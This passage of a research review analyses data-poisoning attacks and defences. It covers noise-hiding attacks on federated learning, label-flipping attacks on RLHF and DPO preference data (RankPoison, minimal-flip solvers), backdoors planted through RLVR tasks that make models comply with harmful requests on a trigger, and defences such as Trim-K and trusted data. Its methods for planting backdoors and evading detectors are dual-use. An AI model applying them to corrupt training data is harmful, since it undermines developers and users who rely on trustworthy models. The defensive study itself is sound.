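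Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, tried the noise-hiding attack on a model trained on about two million readings of household electricity use. The noise is bell-shaped, so shifting it does give the optimal density. The attacker records the shared model's error and uses it to adjust the bias. If the error rises far above its past average, the attacker stops for a round to avoid attention, and if it falls far below, the attacker increases the bias.

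This time the detectors worked. One measures how far each update lies from the average of the others, another compares their errors on test data, and a third raises an alarm if either of the first two does. The study compares the new attack with a crude one that sends random numbers:

| Detector | Accuracy against random updates | Accuracy against the noise-hiding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 92.2% | 85.4% |
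| Error | 86.8% | 74.2% |
| Both combined | 94.6% | 80.8% |

The attack made all three detectors less accurate, but these figures don't show how many attackers escaped. If accuracy is the share of parties that a detector judges correctly, the detector in the first row still caught at least half of the attackers, who made up 30% of the parties. In the other two rows only 10% were malicious, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 90%, and many of the errors must have been false alarms. With a looser setting of the distance detector and 30% attackers, the large initial bias made the false updates easy to detect.

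Hossain and colleagues ran these comparisons at a single privacy budget, 0.7. Unsurprisingly, the results show that a carefully adjusted bias is harder to detect than random numbers, but they don't isolate the effect of the privacy noise.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Your Privacy My Cloak*. Their attackers plant a backdoor, so the model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image. One group of attackers adds privacy noise to its updates, as honest parties do, and a second group adds none. A third group uses the new attack, RING, in which the attackers coordinate their noise so that it adds up to zero across the group. Each update looks noisy by itself, but the server's averaging removes the noise and leaves the backdoor at full strength.

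The researchers tested all three against six published defences. Krum, Flame and MESAS compare updates by measures such as distance or direction, and FreqFed compares their frequency patterns. DeepSight and FLShield examine how the resulting models behave. The table gives results for recognizing handwritten digits, with six attackers among the 30 parties in each round and a privacy budget of 5. Each entry gives the share of triggered images that the model misread as the attackers wanted, then the share of malicious updates that the defence let through.

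| Defence | Without noise | With privacy noise | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 11% (4%) | 96% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Flame | 11% (2%) | 69% (37%) | 100% (92%) |
| Krum | 100% (98%) | 77% (36%) | 100% (97%) |
| FreqFed | 100% (98%) | 12% (7%) | 100% (85%) |
| MESAS | 100% (89%) | 80% (88%) | 98% (79%) |
| FLShield | 92% (45%) | 82% (37%) | 100% (40%) |

The clearest evidence that noise can hide an attack comes from DeepSight, which removed 96% of the malicious updates when they had no noise and none when they did. Noise had the opposite effect on Krum and FreqFed, which let almost all the noiseless malicious updates through and rejected more than half of the honest ones. This is probably because the attackers' updates closely resembled one another, while noise scattered the honest ones and made them look like outliers.

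Across four datasets and six defences, RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added ordinary privacy noise and 51.9% for those who added none. RING needs both strong noise and enough attackers. When the privacy budget was raised to 10, which reduces the noise, its success on the digits fell to between 11% and 14% against Krum, Flame and FreqFed, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. When there are only two attackers, their noise vectors are exact opposites, and MESAS detected this pattern. It accepted only 5% of their updates, and the attack succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 93% when there were four attackers.

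Li and colleagues tested RING on image and text classifiers, not on reinforcement learners. A robot that averages Q-values from its advisors would cancel coordinated noise in the same way, but only if the lying advisors all advised it at the same time. BRNES makes that harder by moving the robots around.

### When noise limits the attacker

Other researchers regard privacy noise as a defence. The survey *More Than Privacy* (2020) reports that, with malicious agents present, agents that shared advice under differential privacy learned better and communicated less than agents that broadcast to one another. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method for routing data packets that adds Laplace noise to accumulated rewards to reduce a malicious agent's impact. Part of the benefit may come from limiting how much a malicious agent can send, since agents in the systems that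 the 2020 survey covers stop communicating once they have used up their privacy budget.

The certified defence of Liu and colleagues provides stronger evidence. Besides the floor on total reward, it can guarantee that poisoning won't change the agent's action in a particular state. The 50 trained policies vote on each action, and if the winner's lead is large enough, no attack below a certain size can change the result. In the game Freeway, raising the training noise from the lowest to the highest level increased the average number of altered trajectories a decision could withstand from 33 to 102, out of 976. The average reward on clean data fell only from 16.9 to 16.0, though it was 20.1 without noise.

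More noise helps the defender here because a trusted trainer adds it after the attacker has acted, so the attacker can't remove it. Noise also makes false records harder to recognize, but this defence doesn't depend on finding them.

In PeLPA, each advisor adds its own noise, and a malicious advisor can replace that noise with any value in the permitted range. The size of that range, the averaging and the weight the advisee gives to advice limit the effect. With four advisors, one malicious advisor can move a Q-value by at most 0.1 × 11.5/4, or about 0.29, in a single round. More noise in the honest advice doesn't reduce this maximum, but it makes the false advice harder to detect.

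Noise that the parties add themselves can still protect against an attacker who controls the data on a device but not the program that adds the noise. In the digit experiments without any other defence, two such attackers among 30 parties succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 89% when they could switch the noise off. With six attackers, the difference almost disappeared (first row of the table).

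A server could also add noise after collecting the updates, which would put it in the same position as the trusted trainer. When Li and colleagues tried this against RING, the attack's success fell from 99.9% to 42.5%, but the model's accuracy on ordinary digits also fell, from 88.2% to 11.2%, because the honest updates now had two layers of noise and the malicious ones only one.

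## Poisoning the human preferences that train language models

In federated learning, attackers tamper with what a model has learned. Attackers can also tamper with the human judgments that a language model learns from. Once a language model can write fluently, its developer usually shows people, called annotators, a prompt with two possible answers and asks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to tune the language model towards answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

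The reward model assumes that annotators choose between answers A and B according to the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If r(A) is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

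Suppose ten annotators compare the same two answers and eight prefer A. The reward difference that best fits their labels is ln(8/2), or 1.39, in favor of A. If an attacker flips one of the eight labels that favor A, the difference drops to ln(7/3), or 0.85.

The effect on the language model depends on the tuning. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original one. If the original model gives both answers equally often, the tuned model gives A e^(lead/β) times as often as B, where the lead is A's reward minus B's. With β at 1, flipping one label reduces A's share from 80% to 70%. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) sets β to 0.1. At that value, the model still gives A almost every time after one flip, but after four flips most of the labels favor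 B and A's share falls below 2%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model. This is possible because the formula that turns scores into a tuned model can be inverted to compute scores from the language model's own probabilities.

Many datasets have only one label for each pair of answers, so no other annotator can outvote a false label. Each label also affects the scores of other answers, because the model learns from features that answers share. For example, a label that wrongly favours a long answer raises the scores of long answers in general.

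### RankPoison

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, an attack that makes a language model write longer answers, which cost more because companies often charge by the token (a word or part of a word). The attacker sees the whole dataset but can only flip labels. RankPoison flips 5% of them, choosing pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred, the lengths differ greatly, and a clean reward model gives both answers similar scores for safety.

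The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 330,000 comparisons. As a baseline, they also flipped 5% of the labels at random among the pairs in which the shorter answer won.

| Training data | Average length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 74 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
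| RankPoison without the rule on similar scores | 116 | 82.4% | 16.7% |
| RankPoison, after a filter | 77 | 65.3% | 12.0% |

Flipping only pairs with similar safety scores weakens the attack but makes it harder to notice. Without that restriction, answers almost doubled in length, but the share of harmful answers also more than doubled, which an ordinary safety test could reveal.

The filter in the last row removes the 5% of training examples that the reward model fits worst. It made the answers somewhat shorter, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. Many of the examples it removed were probably difficult pairs with honest labels.

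### Getting the same effect with fewer flips

Kusaka and colleagues looked for the smallest number of flipped preference labels that produces a given reward model. If the model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the labels influence training only through a total. Each label adds to this total the preferred answer's features minus the other answer's. Two sets of labels with the same total produce the same reward model. Flipping one label on a pair whose answers differ by 2 units in some feature therefore has the same effect as flipping two labels on pairs that differ by 1 unit.

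Let θ₀ be the list of honest labels, θ_A the labels from an existing attack, and Φ the matrix of feature differences. The attacker solves

minimize ‖θ − θ₀‖, subject to Φθ = Φθ_A

where every entry of θ lies between 0 and 1. A standard solver can do this, as it can for the least-change attacks on stored rewards. The solution usually contains fractions, which the attacker has to round to whole labels, so the result is only approximately the same.

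Kusaka and colleagues applied this method to RankPoison and trained three language models with DPO. On a dataset of about 74,000 pairs, it reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13%. On one of about 161,000 pairs, it reduced them by 20% to 30% but also weakened the attack. The smallest model's answers were 27% longer than without an attack, compared with 55% longer under the original RankPoison. On a dataset with fewer training pairs than features, the method did not reduce the number of flips, because there were no interchangeable labels.

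They also proved that when the features are fixed, adding more of them never reduces the number of flips the attacker needs. This may not hold when training also changes the features, as it does in most language models. A flexible model can reach the same scores in many ways, and in the worst case the attacker needs far fewer flips.

### The attack of May 2026

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai treat labels as whole units from the start. Their attacker knows the dataset, the features and the training method, and wants DPO to produce a particular target policy. The attacker can flip existing labels but cannot add pairs or edit answers. The model is log-linear, meaning the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

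The attack is efficient because the effect of flipping a label doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. During training, each label pulls the weights towards the features of the preferred answer. The pull is weaker if the model already gives that answer a high chance of winning. Suppose the chance is 70%. The original label then pulls with a strength of 0.3, and a flipped label would pull with a strength of 0.7 in the opposite direction, a change of 1. If the chance is 90%, the strengths are 0.1 and 0.9, and the change is again 1. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip in advance, without training the model.

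Let vᵢ be β times the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected answer in pair i. At the target policy, the honest data would pull the weights back towards honest behaviour. Calling this pull p, the attacker needs a set F of labels that solves

minimize the number of labels in F, subject to Σ vᵢ = p, summed over F

If the effects of the flipped labels sum to p, they cancel the pull exactly and training settles at the target. For example, suppose there are two features, p is (1.5, 0.5), and three labels have effects of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Flipping the first two works because their effects sum to p. If the sum misses p by a small distance, the trained weights miss the target by at most that distance divided by a constant that measures how sharply the training objective curves.

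Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper proposes two approximate methods:

- The lattice method allows each label any whole-number weight, looks for the combination nearest to p, and uses a penalty to discourage weights other than 0 and 1.
- The greedy method repeatedly picks the label whose effect points most nearly along what remains of p, then subtracts that effect.

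On the same 50 pairs, both found the same flips, but the greedy method was about 5,000 times faster.

Both methods have narrow guarantees. For the lattice method, one theorem rules out weights other than 0 and 1 if the penalty is large enough, and another guarantees the fewest flips if the penalty is small enough. On real data, the first required a penalty of at least 6.7 and the second a penalty of at most 1.3, so no penalty satisfied both. The method still worked at small penalties.

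The greedy method is guaranteed to work only if the effects of different flips point in clearly different directions. Let μ be the similarity of the two most similar effects, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. If all effects are equally large and a solution with K flips exists, the method finds it when μ is below 1/(2K − 1). For ten flips this limit is 0.053. In the real data, μ was 0.81 for a random set of pairs, so the guarantee covered only one flip. For a set the researchers had selected for variety, μ was 0.26, so it covered at most two.

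Yang, Xu and Lai also derive conditions under which no attack can succeed. If a flip has an effect of at most B, then K flips together can cancel a pull of at most

B · √(K + μK(K − 1))

With B = 2 and ten flips, this is 18.2 when μ is 0.81 and 11.6 when μ is 0.26. More varied comparisons therefore limit how far an attacker can push the model, even though they make the right labels easier to find.

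The experiments use Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit votes. For the lattice method, the attacker flipped 7 of 50 labels (14%). The greedy method had to recover an attack that flipped 10 of 401 labels (2.5%). In the test with 50 pairs, the poisoned policy was 0.224 away from the clean one, measured by summing the differences in answer probabilities. In separate tests, the distance from the target was about 0.012.

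These tests favoured the attacker because the researchers chose the labels to flip at random and defined the target as whatever those flips would produce, which guaranteed that a solution existed. An attacker with their own goal, such as praise for a product, might need many more flips or find that no set of flips works. The distance from the target also hardly changed when the lattice method picked mostly wrong labels, so it is a poor measure of how well the method works. The model only ranked existing answers, and in models that also learn their features, the effect of a flip changes during training.

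### Rewards that a program checks

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace human judgment with a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. An attacker without access to that program can't change its verdicts, but can add tasks to the training set. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding tasks is enough to plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with many harmful requests when a prompt contains the attacker's trigger.

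Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 200 poisoned tasks. When the trigger was present, they gave harmful answers 64% to 76% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% after clean training. The poisoning hardly changed their performance in mathematics or their safety without the trigger.

As with reward hacking, checking the rewards would not reveal this attack, because every reward is exactly what the checking program prescribes. The evidence is in the tasks, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger, a lengthy instruction, is easier to detect than the short triggers of other attacks.

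Four existing defences reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average. Two of them were designed against backdoors and worked much better when the same number of poisoned examples entered through supervised training, in which a model imitates written answers. In a small model, these two reduced the supervised attack's success from 79% to between 24% and 29%, while the attack through checked rewards still succeeded about 60% of the time. Longer reasoning did not weaken the attack. In a model trained to reason before answering, the attack succeeded 83% of the time when the reasoning was short and 87% when it was long.

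### Does a larger model need more poison?

Guo and colleagues used the same 200 tasks for three sizes of one model family. On mathematics, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 67% with 7 billion and 64% with 14 billion. The larger models were slightly more resistant, but the attacker did not need proportionally more examples for them. The size of the clean dataset made little difference.

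The experiments on preference data show no consistent trend with model size. Kusaka and colleagues found that when RankPoison corrupted 5% of the labels, answers became 108% longer in a 7-billion-parameter model and 163% longer in a 13-billion-parameter one. On their other dataset, the increases were 29% and 25%.

The number of poisoned examples also depends on the attacker's goal. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses attackers who add false comparisons to push a model to a chosen policy. According to Yang, Xu and Lai's summary, the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the original dataset. An attacker who wants to change a model's ordinary behaviour has to outweigh all the honest data about that behaviour. A backdoor can need only a constant number of examples because the honest data probably don't show how to respond to its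 secret trigger.

### What a false label looks like

Honest annotators disagree so often that a single false label rarely stands out. In the RankPoison experiments, the clean reward model's preferences matched 70% of the honest labels in the test data. A detector that flagged every mismatch would therefore flag about 30% of honest labels. If 5% of all labels were false and the detector caught every one, only about one flag in seven would be correct.

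False labels are hardest to detect when the two answers have similar rewards. If one answer's reward is higher by 3, honest annotators choose it 95% of the time. A detector given this rate needs only one label to identify an annotator who always reports the opposite of an honest choice, with false alarm and miss rates both just under 5%. If the difference is only 0.1, honest annotators choose the better answer 52.5% of the time, and the detector needs about 1,080 labels for the same reliability. The filter against RankPoison had the same problem. Its measure of misfit is 3.05 for a flipped label and 0.05 for an honest one when the rewards differ by 3, but 0.74 and 0.64 when they differ by 0.1.

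However, false labels that serve a common goal can reveal that goal when examined together. Every RankPoison flip turns a win for the shorter answer into a win for the longer one, so flipping 5% of the labels raises the share of wins for longer answers by five percentage points. A defender could ask trusted annotators to label a random sample of pairs from the same source, then compare the share of wins for longer answers with the share in the suspect data. About 1,100 pairs would be enough to keep the rates of false alarms and misses near 5%. This works only if the defender thinks to check length, and checking many properties requires a larger sample.

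The attack of May 2026 leaves no such obvious pattern, because its flips only have to add up to the right total across hundreds of features. But as with stored rewards, the smallest attack is not necessarily the hardest to detect. This one minimizes the number of flips without considering how clear each preference is, so it may flip a label on which all honest annotators would agree, and a reviewer would notice that immediately.

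*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds comparisons favouring answers with a positive or negative mention of a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola. The added comparisons made up 1% to 5% of the data. The reward model's accuracy on clean comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the attack. But on one of the two datasets, the poisoned reward model scored the planted answers above the originally preferred ones 88% of the time, compared with 22% for the clean model.

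The researchers consider the added answers hard to detect because they closely resemble the original ones. But every added pair mentions the same name, so on the smaller dataset the name would appear in at least 4% of all pairs, and a simple word count could expose the attack. The language model's behaviour could also reveal it. In 10 of the 12 cases where the goal was positive mentions, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers after three rounds of tuning, whatever the question.

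### Defences and attackers who know about them

A developer can have several annotators label each pair and take the majority. Suppose one of three annotators always votes for the worse answer. When the better answer leads by 3, the chance that it loses the vote rises from under 1% to about 9%. When it leads by 0.1, the chance rises from 46% to 72%. An attacker who knows about the vote would therefore concentrate on close pairs, as RankPoison already does. Voting also doesn't help if the attacker changes the labels afterward. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) studies an attack of this kind, in which the training platform flips labels on a topic it chooses.

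Robust losses are training rules that tolerate some false labels. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026), earlier work mainly addressed random errors and shifts in the data. Random errors are easier to correct than deliberate ones because they affect all pairs alike. If 10% of labels flip at random, an 80% preference for one response appears as 74%, and a learner that knows the error rate can calculate the original figure. An attacker who concentrates the same number of flips on selected pairs can reverse the preferences in those pairs.

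The October paper proposes Trim-K, a defence against chosen flips. It removes the K pairs whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped, where K is the largest number of false labels the defender expects. A gentler version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. The size of a flip's effect depends only on the two answers, so an attacker cannot disguise a pair by changing its label.

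The researchers tested the defence with 30% of 160,000 labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the KL divergence between the model's choices and those of a model trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the labels with the largest effects, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the gentler version reduced it to 0.064. The gain was much smaller against the greedy attack from May, where a penalty for moving away from the starting model gave a divergence of 0.130 by itself and 0.118 with Trim-K.

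Neither attack is designed to evade the defence. An attacker who knows K and the features can work out which pairs Trim-K will remove and flip only the others. The paper's guarantee covers this case, but it is weak. Let S be the combined effect of the K most influential flips and N the number of pairs. Without a defence, K flips can change the average pull on the weights by at most S/N. The paper's limit for Trim-K adds two non-negative terms to S/N, because removing honest pairs also distorts training. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. It also fails if more than K labels are false, but setting K too high discards honest data. In tests with smaller attacks, the distortion from the defence sometimes outweighed the damage it prevented.

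Trusted data give stronger protection. Baumgärtner and colleagues let a clean reward model choose among answers from a poisoned language model. It picked few answers containing the planted mentions until such answers were the majority. They recommend training the reward model on data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the language model's fine-tuning data. An attacker who knows about the separation then has to poison both datasets. Poisoning the reward model's data alone would probably work only if the clean language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers.

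In all these experiments, researchers poisoned the training data themselves, so the results don't show whether anyone has poisoned the preference data of a deployed model. The argument that such attacks are realistic is based on how developers obtain their data. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that many developers use public preference datasets to save money, and Wang and colleagues note that even professional annotators may have reasons to misreport their preferences.
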